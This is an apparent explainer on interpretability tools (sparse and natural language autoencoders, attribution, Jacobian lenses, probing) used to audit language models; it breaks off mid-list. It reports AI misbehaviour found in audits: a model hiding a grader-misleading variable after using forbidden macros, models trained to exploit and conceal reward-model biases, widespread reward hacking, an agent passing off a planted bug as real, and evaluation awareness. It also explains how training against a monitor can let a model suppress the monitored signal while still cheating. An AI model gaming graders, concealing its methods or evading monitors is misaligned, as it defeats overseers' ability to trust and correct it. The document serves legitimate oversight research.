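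The standard objective favours large components of an activation, even when a small one determines the model's output. Suppose the activation is (3, 0.3), the dictionary has one direction for each number, and λ = 0.8. The loss is lowest when the strengths are 2.6 and 0, because the penalty shrinks the first and outweighs the reduction in error from including the second. The reconstruction, (2.6, 0), still accounts for 97% of the activation's squared size. But if the later layers compute the logit difference between Yes and No as 0.1 times the first number plus 20 times the second, the original activation gives 6.3, and the model outputs Yes with 99.8% probability. The reconstruction gives only 0.26, or 56%, because it omits the second number.

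Real networks are similarly uneven. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) changed activations in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured the effect on its predictions. Changes in some directions had up to 1,000 times the effect of changes in others, and the size of a change did not reliably predict its effect.

### Training on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with a comparison of outputs. They inserted the reconstruction into the network, ran the remaining layers, and minimized

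loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σ cᵢ

where y is the original distribution over next tokens and ŷ is the distribution after the insertion. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. In the example above, a dictionary that kept only the 0.3 would give a logit difference of 6 and still output Yes with 99.8% probability, although it would miss 99% of the activation's squared size.

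Braun and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 that worsened its predictions by about the same amount. The standard dictionary used an average of 69 active features per token, and the end-to-end one used 28. But the end-to-end reconstructions produced different activations in later layers than the original activations did, and training with another random seed produced quite different features. Many dictionaries can apparently preserve the same output, so preserving it is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features. A third version, which also penalized differences in later layers, largely fixed both problems with 37 active features per token. The end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the standard one.

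Layer 10 provides an example of what the standard objective uses its features to represent. Activations there varied most along a direction dominated by extreme values at the first token. The standard dictionary had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from this direction, while the third version had only 2 in the same region. Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's value along this direction with the value from another text, at every token except the first. This hardly changed the output, and it had less effect than the same replacement along any other of the 30 directions with the most variance.

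Olmo and colleagues still trained a TopK autoencoder to minimize reconstruction error, but changed how it selects features. Their version ranks each feature by its strength times (1 + β × slope), where β is a constant and the slope is how steeply the model's prediction error changes as the activation moves along the feature's direction. A weak feature with a steep slope can then replace a strong one that has no effect. This autoencoder reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK one. When they pushed activations along its features, the probability of the associated tokens rose by more than five times as much on average as with the ordinary one, mainly because fewer of its features had no effect.

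| Training objective | Keeps | Tends to discard |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | Features that are large or common | Small features, including some that strongly affect the output |
| Preserve the output | Features that affect predictions on the training text | Features with no effect on that text |
| Reconstruct, but select by slope | Features that are present and have an immediate effect | Features whose effect depends on a large change or on another feature |

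The last two objectives are poorly suited to forecasting. In the bank's original program, a new payee affects the score only during a fraud alert. If the training data contain no alerts, a feature for new payees adds to the sparsity penalty without improving the output, so end-to-end training removes it. Its slope is also zero. The standard objective would keep the feature if it were large enough, because that objective doesn't depend on how the feature affects the output.

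Preserving the model's output is also a broader goal than finding the features that affect its decisions. It covers every next-token prediction, so it includes a feature that switches between "big" and "large" even if the overseer only cares whether the model approves a refund.

### Developments since 2024

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained dictionaries on reconstruction alone and added the output comparison only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the damage that the reconstructions did to predictions. On Gemma-2-2B, it took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it except at the sparsest setting. A very small correction to a finished dictionary achieved more than half of the gain. Standard training therefore seems to find most of the directions that matter for the output, but to make an easily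 corrected error in combining them. This is a milder criticism of standard training than the one Braun and colleagues made. Results on other tests were mixed, as some dictionaries got better at isolating single concepts but performance at removing unwanted correlations fell.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) uses the output comparison in a short second phase of training that changes only the decoder, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses it to evaluate a finished dictionary.

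Good dictionaries are still hard to tell from bad ones. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries by using their features to change a model's output. All of them beat a random direction, which scored 13.4%, but three dictionaries of the same size and sparsity scored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. A dictionary's reconstruction quality did not predict how well it would do.

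Dormant features are especially hard to find when they are rare, because a dictionary learns rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a method that partly compensates for this and detects more rare features in synthetic data, where the true features are known.

Even a good dictionary can give its user too many features to read through. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version had features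 for wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as descriptions of the turn 77% of the time. However, the averaged features were worse for distinguishing one turn from nine others, with a score of 74% against 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging removes details of wording.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic still uses them, alongside a tool that writes its descriptions in English.

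### Natural language autoencoders

The tool is the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, takes only those paragraphs and produces an activation. Training minimizes the average of

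‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the text, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's result. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs degenerated into garble. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of many text snippets. After this stage, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. To check whether the explanations relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, reordered them, and translated them into French. None of these changes reduced reconstruction quality by much.

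The method has the same bias as a standard sparse autoencoder, because its error depends on how much of the activation the text accounts for, regardless of how that part affects the output. Its advantage is an open vocabulary, which lets a verbalizer combine words to describe a situation that no single feature in a sparse autoencoder's fixed dictionary covers.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the language of the answer well before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model had represented the user as a non-native speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left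 the response in the original language. This finding could change what an overseer does, since she can remove those examples. But an auditor might have guessed the cause without the tool, as Claude Opus did in the four cases that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues re-examined.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. A separate analysis that traced the influence of individual features supported the finding that the model had calculated the answer early.

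In the audit, the researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the explanations mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion in its output. The tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

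There is no direct way to check such a count, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the count on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the count. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the count or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. The count is best used for comparisons because, with 50 chances per transcript, its level depends heavily on how many tokens the researcher samples. On one blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test.

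Anthropic later applied the tool to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and had added a variable named No_macro_used with the value True. The tool's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The model's output did not mention this purpose.

### An auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the tool helps an auditor who does not know what is wrong. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, in the reward models that score responses during training. Those other researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The auditor, an AI agent, had to discover the root cause, which was that the model had learned that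 its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

Agents with the natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. According to a summary on the website Noqta, they did so in 12–15% of runs, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Their features covered individual biases, such as the chocolate one, but not the idea that connected them.

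The tool's benefit depended on what other resources the agents had. When they could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they usually found the invented study by themselves, and the tool gave no advantage. It also did not significantly increase the number of biases they found. The tool had to read the right layer, since a version trained on a later one mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

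The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. An explanation that mentions the study might draw on the activation, on the verbalizer's own knowledge, or on both. The source matters to someone who wants to list what the model represented at a particular token, but it hardly matters to an auditor, because the knowledge came from the audited model either way.

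### Invented content

The explanations often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a second model check many of the explanations' statements against the text. Statements about broad themes were more accurate than statements about specific details. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant throughout training. Statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true.

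These checks cover only statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. The same rules of thumb may not apply to statements about the model itself, such as "the model suspects a test".

Editing an explanation gives some evidence about such statements. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number, while its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This made odd answers more common than a random change did. The result supports the explanation in that case, though the behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

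The tool also has to generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. It is better suited to suggesting hypotheses about a few transcripts than to monitoring a model continuously.

### Monitoring for reward hacking

A probe takes little enough compute to run that it can monitor a model constantly. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut its developers did not intend, such as finding the answer key. Goodfire tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. Its definition is broad enough to include copying a remembered solution when the instructions say to solve the problem, as well as breaking into a grader.

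The researchers found the signal using difference in means. They averaged the activations for simple synthetic code examples with reward hacking, did the same for examples without it, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction, and an activation's score is how far it extends along it. To check what the direction represents, they searched internet text for high-scoring passages and found several, including one about computers built to do well only on speed tests and one about an AI that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

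Goodfire reports that the probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when reading the model's written reasoning, and generalize well beyond the data used to build them. Even if the signal they detect doesn't cause the hacking, a developer can use the probes to pause an attempt or to find tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

How much she can rely on an alarm depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of hacked attempts and 5% of honest ones. If half of all attempts involve hacking, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If the developer repairs the tasks and hacking drops to 1% of attempts, only about 15% are correct, although the monitor's error rates are the same. She can still send flagged attempts to a human reviewer, but if she stops them all automatically, most of them will be honest attempts.

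### When the model changes

A monitor that works today may fail after more training, probably sooner if it relies on a signal that is only a by-product of the behaviour it tracks. Training that preserves the behaviour must preserve some cause of it, but need not preserve the by-product. The speech models that Shen and colleagues studied fit this pattern. After retraining for transcription, speech sounds remained easy to decode up to the last layer, while speaker identity became harder to decode. Retraining for speaker identification had the opposite effect. The researchers fitted new probes to each model. A probe carried over from the old model could do worse, because the information may also have moved to a different direction.

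A monitor that tracks a cause can also go out of date, because the network may learn a second route to the same behaviour, and the original signal would then miss some cases. Whether a signal is a cause therefore affects how quickly a monitor is likely to go out of date, but doesn't guarantee that it will last or fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool transfers well between related versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. Goodfire's evidence of generalization concerns new data, not new versions of the model.

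The risk is greatest when the developer trains against the monitor. If she lowers the reward whenever the score is high, the model can increase its reward either by hacking less or by producing a lower score. If the score measures only a by-product of hacking, the model can lower it and go on hacking just as effectively. Lowering the score also reduces the hacking if the score measures a cause of it, at least until the network finds another route. Discarding flagged attempts creates a weaker version of the same pressure, because the hacked attempts that remain in the training data are the ones the monitor missed.

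A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the score out of training and by testing the probe on newly labelled examples after each update. Such testing is feasible for reward hacking, since a reviewer can often tell from the files and the transcript whether the model cheated. But no reviewer can label whether the model had an unspoken suspicion of being tested, so the developer would find it much harder to notice that a monitor for that had stopped working.

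## Ranking features by their effect on the output

A model can represent millions of features, and most descriptions of them don't show which ones affect the output. The direct test is to remove one feature, run the model again and compare the results. But at a tenth of a second per run, removing a million features one at a time would take 28 hours, and testing every pair would take about 1,600 years. Researchers therefore use attribution to estimate the effects of many features at once, and intervene only on a shortlist.

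### Choosing a measure of the output

Attribution needs a single number y that stands for the output. The simplest choice is the logit of one token, but only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of Yes from 8 to 6 and the logit of No from 7 to 5. The difference between them is still 1, so Yes is as likely relative to No as it was before.

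The difference between the two logits avoids this mistake but misses a feature that makes the model refuse to answer. The log-probability of Yes accounts for every alternative but doesn't show which of them became more likely.

A long agent run is harder to reduce to one number. The model picks tokens one by one, edits files and reads test results, and none of these steps changes smoothly with its activations. A researcher can hold the transcript fixed and add up the log-probabilities of everything the model wrote. But in a 300-token email, features for wording may outrank the few that determined whether the model sent it. She can instead use the score at the token where the model begins to send the email, if she can find that token.

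The alternative is to grade the whole outcome, which requires new runs for every change. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, did this for honesty. The researchers gave 27 long transcripts to Claude Haiku 4.5, in which an agent had failed to find a bug and planted one itself, and asked for a progress report. A grader scored each report from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Training the model to write ethical reflections when interrupted lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.07, although the test never asked for a reflection. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised it to 0.22. Each condition required 135 graded reports, five per transcript, which is practical for one group of directions but not for each of a million features.

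### Gradient times activation

The cheapest estimate multiplies a feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

contribution of fᵢ ≈ fᵢ × ∂y/∂fᵢ

A backward pass, which developers also use in training, computes all the slopes together, so one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every feature. If y is a weighted sum of the features, each estimate equals the drop in y from removing that feature.

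Networks are not weighted sums, and the estimate can fail completely. Consider

y = ReLU(1 − f)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. At f = 3, 1 − f is −2, so y is 0. A slightly larger or smaller f also gives 0, so the slope is 0 and the estimated contribution is 3 × 0 = 0. Yet removing f raises y from 0 to 1.

A feature that prevents a harmful action could behave like this. If f represented "the user has not given permission" and y were the tendency to delete files, this method would rank f among the features with no effect. The more strongly f suppressed y, the less a small change in f would affect y.

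### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a path from a baseline f⁰ to the actual values f:

contribution of fᵢ = (fᵢ − fᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂fᵢ (f⁰ + α(f − f⁰)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is −1 as f rises from 0 to 1 and 0 as f rises from 1 to 3. The average slope is −1/3, so the contribution is 3 × (−1/3) = −1. This is correct, because y is 1 lower when f is 3 than when f is 0.

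In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over several points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Too few points give an inaccurate estimate. In this example, two evenly spaced points (f = 0.75 and f = 2.25) give −1.5, and ten give −0.9.

For a single feature, this method is needlessly indirect, since one run without the feature gives the exact result. It saves compute only when many features move along the path together, and it then has to divide any effect that depends on a combination of features among them. For example, the bank's screening program computes the score z = 2a + 0.1b + 3ct − 1. A large weekday payment to a new payee during an alert scores 4, compared with −1 when every feature is 0, so the features together add 5.

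| Feature | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Drop in z if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (large amount) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c (new payee) | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| t (alert) | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Integrated gradients splits the joint effect of c and t equally, so its contributions add up to the actual change of 5. The other two columns include the joint effect twice, but they correctly give the result of removing c or t alone. The choice depends on whether the researcher wants to account for the score or predict the result of an intervention. None of the columns shows that the program would still stop the payment after any one of the three removals.

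### Attribution patching

Zero is often a strange baseline, since no real input may produce it. Activation patching compares two inputs instead, such as a payment to a new payee and the same payment to a known one. It copies a component's activation a′ from one run into the other, where the activation was a, and measures y(a′) − y(a). Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the slopes:

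y(a′) − y(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇y(a)

For N components, activation patching needs N separate runs. Attribution patching needs one forward pass for each input and one backward pass in total.

Attribution estimates vary greatly in accuracy. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested a robot-control model called π0.5 and found no significant correlation between the estimates and the effects measured by patching (r = 0.089). One type of change to the input had the largest positive estimate, but its effect measured by patching was negative.

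According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), most of the error arises in the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang write the main part of this error as ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H contains the second derivatives of y, which describe how the slopes change. They divide the absolute value of this term by that of the original estimate to get a reliability score. If the estimate is 0.5 and the term is −0.6, the score is 1.2, and even the sign of the estimate is doubtful.

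Applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang report that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size. But even a single-step correction takes one forward and two backward passes, and the formula applies to one component at a time. Patching that component directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

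The correction also fails on the ReLU example. At f = 3 the second derivative is 0 as well, so the corrected estimate is still 0. Five steps from 3 down to 0 give 0.6 instead of 1. (The theory behind the method assumes a smooth function, which ReLU is not.)

A simpler remedy is to use a few exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates. In a small test on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. Errors on a single prompt also tended to have the same sign. They therefore patched a small sample of components, took the median error and shifted all the remaining estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17–26% lower with this method than when the same compute was used to check the largest estimates.

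Checking only the largest estimates would miss a feature like f, whose estimate is 0. *AtP* (2024) describes two common ways for attribution patching to miss an important component. Attention may be so concentrated on one token that a small change does not move it, or large positive and negative effects may cancel. The paper also recommends patching random subsets of the low-ranked components to put an upper bound on the missed effects. If a researcher tests 300 low-ranked features at random and none has a large effect, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all low-ranked features do, but in a dictionary of a million features that could still be almost 10,000.

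Attribution is still better than some alternatives. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared it with a coefficient-based score for finding features related to a task. For the features with the largest coefficients, attribution predicted the effect of steering, while the coefficients overestimated it by a factor of about 100.

### Attribution graphs

A ranking doesn't show how a feature affects the output. Attribution graphs apply the same arithmetic between features, so a researcher can follow an effect through the network. They often use features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns features that reproduce the computations of the small networks in each layer, rather than the activations at one layer. Goodfire trained such transcoders on GPT-2 in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* and tested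 them on a task whose mechanism researchers already understood.

The researcher holds the model's attention pattern fixed, which makes the connections between features linear. The strength of a connection is then the first feature's value times its weight on the second. Suppose feature p has a value of 2 and a weight of 1.5 on feature q. It then contributes 3 to q. If q has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on the logit difference, it contributes 2 to the logit difference. Three quarters of q's value comes from p, so p contributes 1.5 to the logit difference through q.

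| Method | Cost for N features on one input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or patching each feature | N forward passes | Too slow for millions of features |
| Gradient times activation | One forward and one backward pass | Misses effects that small changes do not reveal |
| Integrated gradients, all features together | One forward and one backward pass per point on the path | Depends on the baseline and divides joint effects |
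| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Same as gradient times activation |
| Attribution graph | About one backward pass per feature whose causes the researcher traces | Holds attention fixed and omits inactive features |

The last weakness matters for features that prevent something. In the ReLU example, y is 0 because f suppresses it, so neither y nor the connection from f to y would appear in a graph of active features. The graph also cannot show why the model attended to one token and not another.

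### Descriptions based on inputs

A researcher who has a shortlist of features still needs to know how each one affects the output. A language model usually writes the labels from the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so they describe what activates the feature rather than what it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. The two topics are connected because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but an auditor who knew only that the feature was active on business competition would not expect amplifying it to produce text about war.

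Vocabulary projection and token change are two ways to describe a feature by its output. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the model's final matrix and lists the tokens whose logits rise or fall the most. Token change amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits actually change the most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

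In one test of descriptions against the output, a judge read three sets of text, each generated with a different feature amplified, and chose the set that matched a given description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma-2, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on inputs, 56.5% with vocabulary projection and 54.9% with token change.

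The input descriptions better predicted which texts would activate a feature. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for vocabulary projection. Combining all the methods generally worked best on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. In 41 cases the two were similar, and in 23 the output description was more general. In another 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13 they had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

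Output descriptions can also help find inputs for features that seem dead, meaning that no text in a large dataset activates them. Prompts written from the output descriptions of 1,850 such features activated 62% of those from the main activations and 9% of those from the small networks inside the layers. Most successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token, so the dataset missed some inputs that activate these features, but ordinary users may never supply them.

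These methods have limits. They can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, which excludes a feature for position in a sentence. The judge's test also amplifies features, possibly beyond the range that real inputs produce. Vocabulary projection leaves out everything that later layers do with a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) found that, in the middle layers, neither the activating texts nor the projection reliably described a feature's effect. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) extends the projection to include effects that pass through later parts of the network.

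### Two features for green

Those later layers matter because features that look similar can connect to different features there. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues at Anthropic tested two similar-looking features for the color green. The one that changed the answer about grass connects to later features for naming colors in several languages, including one that makes the model output the word "green". The other connects to features that predict the digits of a hex code.

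The researchers rank these connections by a measure called TWERA, which combines the weight between two features with how often they are active together. A large weight has little effect if the two features are never active on the same text. Including how often features are active together makes the ranking more realistic for ordinary inputs, but it lowers the rank of connections that matter only in rare situations. In the bank's program, new payees and alerts would rarely occur together, so a measure like TWERA would rank their connection low.

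To test the approach, the team collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. The normalized rank of the correct feature is (its position − 1)/(group size − 1), so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank |
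|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections help more than promoted tokens do. The best score, 0.355, puts the correct feature at position 2.4 on average in a group of five, compared with 2.8 for activating texts alone and 3 for guessing. This covers 29% of the distance from guessing to a perfect ranking. The test deliberately grouped features that looked alike, which made it hard. Ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The team also applied the method to features for "desperation" in a blackmail scenario.

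Overall, neither descriptions nor attribution can yet replace interventions. They are useful for deciding which interventions to try.

### The Jacobian lens

All these methods start from a particular output or feature. An overseer reading a transcript may have neither, and may want to know which concepts could affect what the model says. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

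The lens uses the same slopes as attribution, averaged over many contexts. If h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation after the last layer at the same or a later token t′, then

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. J_ℓ is a matrix that estimates how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final activations. To read an activation h, the researcher computes

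lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the model's final matrix, norm is its usual rescaling step and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ and applies the final steps directly, as vocabulary projection does. That works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones.

Each token also has its own direction at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes it as the direction in which a small change raises the token's score most steeply, averaged over contexts. Researchers can therefore use the lens to change activations as well as read them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction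 changed the answer to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

The lens directions in use at any moment account for at most 10% of the variance in an activation, but they produce much of the effect on the model's answers in these reasoning tasks. The researchers built separate probes for the unspoken step on 90 prompts and split each probe's direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part, which had roughly 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer as expected on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. This is good evidence for studying a small, selected part of what a model represents, at least for reasoning of this kind.

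Using the lens takes little compute once a researcher has computed the matrices. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. The reviewer expects the lens to produce false positives and miss some concepts, and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The lens may work less well on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that, on one measure, the logit lens outperformed it at all 11 layers.

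### Improvements, and what the lens leaves out

The original lens produces mostly noise in the first third of a model. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes part of this noise to errors that build up during the backward pass, and changes that pass to reduce them. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, the modified lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the original did not show it until layer 20, even though the concept was already present in the early layers.

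In October 2026, Anthropic described another extension, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations at each layer and computes a separate matrix for each group. It then combines these matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor results. It also includes the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

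The J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, so it averages over contexts. In the bank's program, the slope of the score with respect to a new payee is 3 during an alert and 0 otherwise. If one payment in 10,000 occurs during an alert, the average slope is 0.0003. The slope for a weekend is always 0.1, so an averaged measure would give weekends more than 300 times as much weight as new payees, although a weekend never changes a decision.

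Averaging the slope over contexts can also help. In the ReLU example, the slope is 0 at f = 3, but an average that included contexts with f below 1 would be negative, showing that f suppresses the output.

The lens's format causes other omissions. The lens has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them.

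A concept can appear in the lens without affecting the task at hand. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared whether they asked it to name the language or to continue the text. When they swapped the Spanish direction for the French one, Claude said the language was French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

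Claude can continue a text with line breaks at the right width, which requires keeping some track of how many characters are in a line. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the count, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

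The researchers conclude that well-practised computations can bypass the representations the lens reads. They warn that a harmful behaviour could do the same if training reinforced it enough, and they do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

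## Testing use by intervention

Attribution narrows millions of features to a shortlist. To check whether a network uses a feature on that list, a researcher changes the feature during a run and compares the output with that of an unchanged run.

Amnesic probing is an early version of this test. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and deleted the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes trained on what was left, until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done 94% of the time before any removal.

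| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's last layer contained information about where phrases start, but removing it did not make the model's predictions worse. The predictions did depend on part of speech, since removing that information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by only 4. The random control matters because removing many directions can lower accuracy whatever they encode. Removing grammatical relations caused the largest drop, 87 points, but it took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random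 lowered accuracy by 82 points. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict the effect of removal.

These results also depend on the task. BERT could see the word it was predicting in these runs, which is why its accuracy began at 94%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy began at 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions, so BERT may use that information slightly.

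Neuroscientists had already drawn a similar distinction for brains. In 2017, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues proposed in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* that a neural code should include only activity that both carries information about a stimulus and informs the animal's choice. For example, the exact timing of a neuron's spikes may reveal the color of a light, but the animal can't use that information if the next circuit responds only to the number of spikes per second.

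A signal can even predict both the stimulus and the choice when the two are unrelated. Suppose the signal is 0 or 1 for a blue light and 2 or 3 for a green one, with all four values equally common, and the animal turns left when the signal is odd and right when it is even. The signal predicts both the color and the turn perfectly, even though the turn doesn't depend on the color. The software toolbox *MINT* therefore estimates "intersection information", the part of the information in neural activity that is about both the stimulus and the choice. Panzeri and colleagues recommend using such statistics to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the activity directly.

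### Ablation, patching and steering

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1, so that v·h measures how far h extends along v. The three standard interventions replace h with h′:

- ablation: h′ = h − (v·h)v
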